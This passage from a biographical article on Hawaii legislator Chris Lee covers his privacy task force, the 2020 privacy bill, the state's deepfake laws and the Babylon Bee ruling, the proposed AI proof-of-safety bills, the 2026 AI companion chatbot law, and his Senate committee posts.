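The task force's other recommendations on personal data went much further. Companies would need explicit consent to use, share or sell identifying data, and people could have their data deleted. The task force separately recommended requiring consent before anyone sold a person's location or browsing history, and creating a public register of data brokers, companies that trade in information about people they have no direct dealings with. It also wanted police to get a warrant before obtaining electronic communications. The general consent proposal was the broadest but the least developed, and the members had not had time to review any draft law on it.

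The task force recommended only further study of facial recognition. The ACLU argued that the technology misidentifies women and ethnic minorities more often than other people. Police and prosecutors answered that they used it only to identify possible suspects, with many safeguards. Honolulu police rules, for example, did not allow an arrest based on a match alone. The prosecutor's office also supplied reports suggesting that the technology was more accurate and less biased than the ACLU's evidence indicated. Everyone agreed that tracking people in real time without consent would be a serious risk. Hawaii had no law on the subject and no agency in charge of it.

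The members did agree to recommend a ban on the "unauthorized use" of deepfakes. The report discussed fake pornography and fake videos of politicians, including an altered video of Nancy Pelosi that many people had shared as real. The draft laws before the task force, from the Honolulu prosecutor's office and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, covered only nude and sexual images.

One of the sixteen protections was a right not to have a business make decisions about you by an automated process alone. This came closer to later debates about AI, but the task force listed it without examining it in detail or making a recommendation.

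### The 2020 privacy bill

Lee turned much of the report into House Bill 2572, which he alone introduced, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *HB2572 HD2 Testimony* (2020). As Judiciary chair, he now had the control over hearings that he had lacked with loot box legislation. His committee amended the bill, then recommended bringing it back for a public hearing on the new text (Hawaii State Legislature, *HB2572 HD1 HSCR284*, 2020).

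The bill was stricter than California's new privacy law on location and browsing data. It would have required companies to get a customer's permission before selling the data, whereas California let them sell it unless the customer objected. Five advertising groups told legislators that this would "undermine the ad-supported internet" and overwhelm people with requests for consent, according to StateScoop's *Advertisers don’t like Hawaii’s sweeping new privacy bill*. The second complaint has some force, although companies could avoid the requests by not selling the data.

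The state's chief information officer backed the consent rules. The Office of Consumer Protection supported the wider definition of personal data but called the register of data brokers unnecessary, and legislators removed the register. The actors' union supported the bill because it also banned deepfakes that showed people nude or engaged in sexual conduct.

The House passed the bill. In June a Senate draft, the Hawaii State Legislature's *HB2572 SD1* (2020), added the argument that rules on consent had become more urgent because governments and businesses were considering using location data to trace people exposed to COVID-19. On July 2 the Senate Judiciary Committee deferred the bill, according to LegiScan's *HI HB2572* (2020), and it died. Four months later Lee won a seat in the Senate, where he took up deepfakes again.

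## Senate work on deepfakes and AI, and Lee's present posts

In the Senate, Lee has worked mostly on transportation, land and culture, while other senators have led on deepfakes and AI. His main link to the deepfake laws is the privacy task force he co-chaired in the House, because the Legislature acted on one of its recommendations in his first year as a senator.

### Elections and committee posts

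Lee's Senate district, the 25th, includes Kailua, Waimanalo and Hawaii Kai. In 2020 Lee won it with 65.0% of the vote, beating the Republican Kristina Kim-Marshall by 17,733 votes to 9,567. In 2022 he won 70.3% against another Republican, Brian Lauro, beating him by 14,865 to 6,280, according to Ballotpedia. He was unopposed in both Democratic primaries. In 2026 he beat a primary challenger, Bobby Silva, and had no opponent in the general election.

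The posts for 2021 and 2022 in the table below come from Ballotpedia. The later ones come from Public Access Room's *Senate* (2025) and Public Access Room's *Senate* (2026), official sheets issued by the Legislature's help office for the public.

| Date | Chair of | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | Transportation | Member of Judiciary and of Economic Development and Tourism |
| June 2025 | Transportation and Culture and the Arts | Vice chair of Labor and Technology; member of Ways and Means; assistant majority whip |
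| January 2026 | Water, Land, Culture and the Arts | Vice chair of Public Safety and Military Affairs; member of Transportation and of Ways and Means; assistant majority whip |

As vice chair of Labor and Technology, Lee had a formal role in AI policy, but it was limited because the chair, Henry Aquino, decided what the committee heard. By late January 2026 Brandon Elefante had become chair and Lee had left the committee.

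Ballotpedia also lists Lee as the committee's vice chair for 2023 and 2024. This is doubtful for at least part of that time, because Murdock addressed Sharon Moriwaki as vice chair in February 2024 (*Written Testimony of Douglas Murdock*, 2024).

Hawaii passed little AI legislation in 2025, when official records do show Lee as vice chair. The Council of State Governments found that Hawaii had introduced more bills on AI innovation and development than any other state. All the Hawaii bills the council tracked died, including one for a statewide data and AI governance center, according to Civil Beat (2025).

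### The 2021 deepfake privacy law

Lee's 2020 privacy bill, which included a ban on sexual deepfakes, died in the Senate. A narrower measure passed the following year as Act 59, making it a crime to intentionally create certain kinds of deepfake images or videos, or to disclose or threaten to disclose them.

The Act put this conduct under an existing offense, violation of privacy in the first degree, with some exemptions. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Act 59* (2021) makes that offense a class C felony, the lowest grade of felony in Hawaii, and lets a court order the recordings destroyed.

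LegiScan's *HI SB309* (2021) lists Senator Karl Rhoads, not Lee, as the bill's only sponsor. But the findings in the Hawaii State Legislature's final text cite the task force's recommendation to ban the unauthorized use of deepfakes. Lee deserves some credit for getting the idea into an official report, and Rhoads for getting the law passed.

### The election deepfake law

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls with a fake recording of President Joe Biden telling them not to vote. Hawaii's legislators were already considering a law on election deepfakes, and Senate Bill 2687 became Act 191 that July. Civil Beat's *Lawmakers Move To Curb Use Of Deepfakes In Political Ads* (2024) names Rhoads as the bill's author, while Bill Sponsor's *Hawaii Senate Bill 2687* (2024) lists Rhoads and Angus McKelvey as its sponsors.

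Lee was not among the senators who negotiated the final text, but he voted for it. LegiScan's *HI SB2687* (2024) records a final Senate vote of 24 to 1, with nobody absent and only Brenton Awa, a Republican, against.

The Act banned the reckless distribution of "materially deceptive media" between the start of February and the general election in even-numbered years. To break the law, a person also had to disregard the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted. US District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the definition. The material had to:

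- be an advertisement, which the Act defined as almost any communication that identified a candidate or ballot question and took a side;
- show a person saying or doing something that the person had not said or done;
- be convincing enough to make a reasonable viewer or listener believe it;
- be made with AI or other digital technology.

Broadcasters were exempt unless they had helped make the material. Online platforms and makers of AI tools were generally exempt too, but a platform lost the exemption if it knew the content was deceptive and intended to deceive a Hawaii resident.

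Anyone else could avoid liability by adding a disclaimer. A video's disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. The maker of an altered image or recording also had to cite the original.

A first offense was a petty misdemeanor, and a second within five years was a misdemeanor. An offense intended to cause violence or bodily harm was a felony. The people depicted and groups representing voters likely to be deceived could also sue for damages.

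### The Babylon Bee lawsuit

The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who posts about politics, sued over the Act in June 2025. They argued that it made political speech a crime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Satirical Babylon Bee Sues Over Hawaii Election Deepfake Law* (2025).

O'Brien wanted to post an AI-generated image of President Donald Trump endorsing Governor Josh Green, and others of Green holding signs, one reading "Satire and parody require labels". O'Brien did not want to add a disclaimer or risk prosecution, so O'Brien planned to post none of them.

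The ban did not cover satire that no reasonable person would believe. This gave the Bee limited protection, because people had mistaken some of its articles for real news. The disclaimer also suited satire poorly, since it had to be at least as large as the joke's text.

On January 30, 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for the Bee and O'Brien, three days before the ban was due to take effect again for that year's elections. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reports that she held the Act unconstitutional. Calvert's *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026) says she also permanently barred the state from enforcing it, and welcomes the ruling as a victory for satire.

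One of the judge's reasons was that the state had less restrictive ways to protect elections. The Washington Times (2026) quotes the judge as saying the state had not shown that educating voters about digital media and politics would be "less effective than Act 191".

Supporters of the law could answer that education works slowly, while a convincing fake can spread in the last days of a campaign. But the Act was also weak against such fakes, because an anonymous caller with a fake recording is unlikely to add a disclaimer and hard to find before election day. The people most likely to comply were identifiable speakers such as O'Brien.

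The state does not appear to have appealed. The case did not concern Act 59, the deepfake privacy law.

### Proof of safety before deployment

The most ambitious AI proposal in Hawaii in these years would have required proof that an AI product was safe before anyone could deploy it in the state. It came before the Senate as Senate Bill 2572 in 2024 and again as Senate Bill 2923 in 2026.

LegiList's *SB 2923* (2026) lists Mike Gabbard, who had negotiated several of the energy and climate laws with Lee, as the sponsor of the 2026 bill. LegiScan's *HI SB2572* (2024) records one Democratic sponsor for the 2024 bill. That was probably also Gabbard, since the two bills' summaries are almost identical, but the similarity does not rule out Lee.

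The later bill, the Hawaii State Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would have created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Safety and Regulation in the state's commerce department. The office would have written rules, investigated companies, taken reports from the public and sorted AI systems by risk. Developers of riskier products would have faced a higher standard of proof. Each day of a violation would have been a separate offense subject to a fine, but the bill left the amount blank.

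The bill relied on the precautionary principle, which it defined as a duty to act against a substantial possible risk even if the evidence is speculative. Its findings cited open letters from 2023 in which academics and industry leaders compared the danger from advanced AI to pandemics and nuclear war. They also listed more immediate problems, such as bias, misinformation and cyberattacks.

The case for the rule is that regulators usually act after a product has hurt people, which is too late if the harm is catastrophic. Developers also know more about their products than the state does, so it makes sense for them to produce the evidence. Governments already require this of drug companies.

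The state's own technology office opposed the 2024 version, as Murdock, then the chief information officer, told the Senate. There are three main difficulties with the rule:

- **Scope.** Many everyday programs, from spam filters to phone cameras, contain AI. The bill did not define an "artificial intelligence product" or exempt low-risk ones, and it applied to any "person" who deployed one. A shop that added a chatbot to its website might have needed to file proof of safety.
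- **Evidence.** No accepted test can show that a general-purpose AI system is safe in all its uses, and the bill did not explain what would count as proof. Supporters can reply that this is a reason not to deploy such systems yet. In practice, though, the office would have had to choose between accepting weak evidence and banning most new products.
- **Reach.** A state can control what companies deploy within its borders, but the gravest risks in the findings do not stop there. A dangerous system built and used elsewhere could still harm people in Hawaii.

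The drafting also left unclear whether a company needed approval before deploying its product. The main section's heading referred to "prior written approval", but its text required only that someone submit proof to the office. A company could have argued that it was free to deploy as soon as it filed the proof.

Limiting the bill to high-risk systems would have addressed much of the scope problem. The lack of a reliable test is harder to fix, because tests are least reliable for the advanced systems that most worried the bill's supporters.

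Neither bill got past its first committees. The committees on Commerce and Consumer Protection and on Labor and Technology heard the 2024 bill together on February 15 and deferred it the same day. The House turned its matching bill into a proposal for a working group, according to the University of Hawaii's *Legislature tackles artificial intelligence*. The last action listed for the 2026 bill is its referral to committees on January 30. By then Lee was no longer on Labor and Technology, but he sat on Ways and Means, which would have considered the bill later.

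### The chatbot law of 2026

The AI law that did pass in 2026, Act 248 (Senate Bill 3001), was much narrower. It covers AI companions, chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship with the user.

In 2025, Representative Trish La Chica tried to make businesses disclose when customers were dealing with AI, according to Civil Beat's *State Lawmakers Want To Protect Hawaiʻi Kids From AI Chatbots* (2026). That bill failed, but legislators returned to the subject the next year. When Senate Bill 3001 passed, Senator Jarrett Keohokalole, then chair of Commerce and Consumer Protection, spoke for it in a statement the Hawaii House Democrats published. Big Island Video News (2026) also describes him as a co-introducer.

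Lee's recorded part in the bill was his vote. FastDemocracy's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that all 25 senators, including Lee, voted for it before it went to the House. Green signed it on July 14.

The Act, published as the Hawaii State Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), requires companies to tell users that a companion is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide or self-harm, which must include referring them to crisis services, and must not present the companion as a provider of mental health care.

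Further rules apply when a company knows, or is reasonably certain, that a user is under 18:

- The company must keep a notice on screen, or give one at the start of each session and at least once an hour.
- The companion must not discourage the user from leaving.
- The company must take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content.
- Parents must have tools to manage screen time and account settings.
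- The company must not hand out rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep the user engaged.

The last rule recalls Lee's campaign against loot boxes, but there is no evidence that Lee wrote it.

Legislators wanted to avoid making companies collect identity documents to check ages. This protects privacy but lets children escape the rules for minors more easily by claiming to be adults. The definition of a companion is narrow, requiring that a system remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a personal dialogue. A general chatbot that a teenager uses for emotional support may not meet all three conditions.

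The state can treat violations as unfair or deceptive business practices, but users cannot sue under the Act. Starting in 2028, companies must report each year to the health department on their crisis referrals and safeguards.

Green signed a second AI law the same day. Act 247, another Hawaii State Legislature bill titled *A Bill for an Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), deals with realistic digital imitations of real people. Keohokalole said it would protect people's control over their own voices.

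*We Can And Should Do Better Next Session On AI* (Fukumoto, 2026) reports that legislators in 48 states introduced 1,263 AI measures in 2026 and agreed most on child safety. Fukumoto counted Hawaii's companion law among at least six of its kind and called it the clearest example of what the session did well, but noted that many of the state's other AI bills failed.

### Lee's own bills and views

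The titles of Lee's recent bills show other priorities. Civil Beat's *Bills* lists 2025 bills on non-compete clauses, insurance and environmental fees, and LegiPlex's *Chris Lee 2025 Regular Session* (2025) lists bills on vehicle safety and geothermal energy. One of the 2025 bills, on motor vehicles, became law that June. His 2026 bills included a ban on minimum parking requirements, a conservation sanctuary and solar microgrids for community health centers, according to LegiList. None of these titles mentions AI or deepfakes.

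Lee files many bills. In one session, when he still chaired the Committee on Transportation and Culture and the Arts, Civil Beat's legislator database listed 179 under his name. Seven had passed, 166 had failed and six were pending.

Lee does not appear to have made any widely reported statement about the risks of AI itself. The closest are his 2017 warnings about automation and jobs. That autumn, the Stanford Basic Income Lab and the Economic Security Project paid for him to attend events, according to Civil Beat's records of sponsored travel. In January 2019 the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, spent $2,177 on his trip to its electronics show. These trips suggest a continuing interest in technology and its effects on work, but they do not show his position on AI regulation.

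Lee's votes for the two bills also reveal little, since nearly all his colleagues voted the same way. The Senate passed the chatbot bill unanimously and the election deepfake bill with one vote against.

### Posts for the 2027 session

The Senate announced its new leaders and committee chairs in early November 2026 for the session that opens on January 20, 2027. It will have 13 committees instead of 15, and Democrats will hold 22 of its 25 seats, according to Maui News' *State Senate announces leadership, committee assignments* (2026).

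Lee remains chair of Water, Land, Culture and the Arts. He is no longer an assistant majority whip and is not on the leadership list in Maui Now's *Maui Senators identified for committee chair and vice chair assignments* (2026). According to the fuller lists in Big Island Now's *Hawaiʻi Senate leadership, committee appointments announced for 34th Legislature* (2026), he also goes from vice chair to member of the public safety committee, now called Public Safety, Resiliency and Military Affairs, and leaves Transportation. His seat on Ways and Means is unconfirmed for the new session. Wikipedia and Ballotpedia have continued to list older posts.

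Elefante remains chair of the Labor and Technology Committee, with Lamosao as vice chair, and Lee is not a member. In late November the committee and its House counterpart held a joint briefing on AI in government, privacy and cybersecurity, according to Maui Now's *Legislative briefing focuses on responsible AI policy, cybersecurity* (2026).

If a bill like Senate Bill 2923 were introduced again and sent to the same committees, its first hearing would depend on Elefante and on Troy Hashimoto, the new chair of Commerce and Consumer Protection. Lee could vote on it in committee only if he still sat on Ways and Means.
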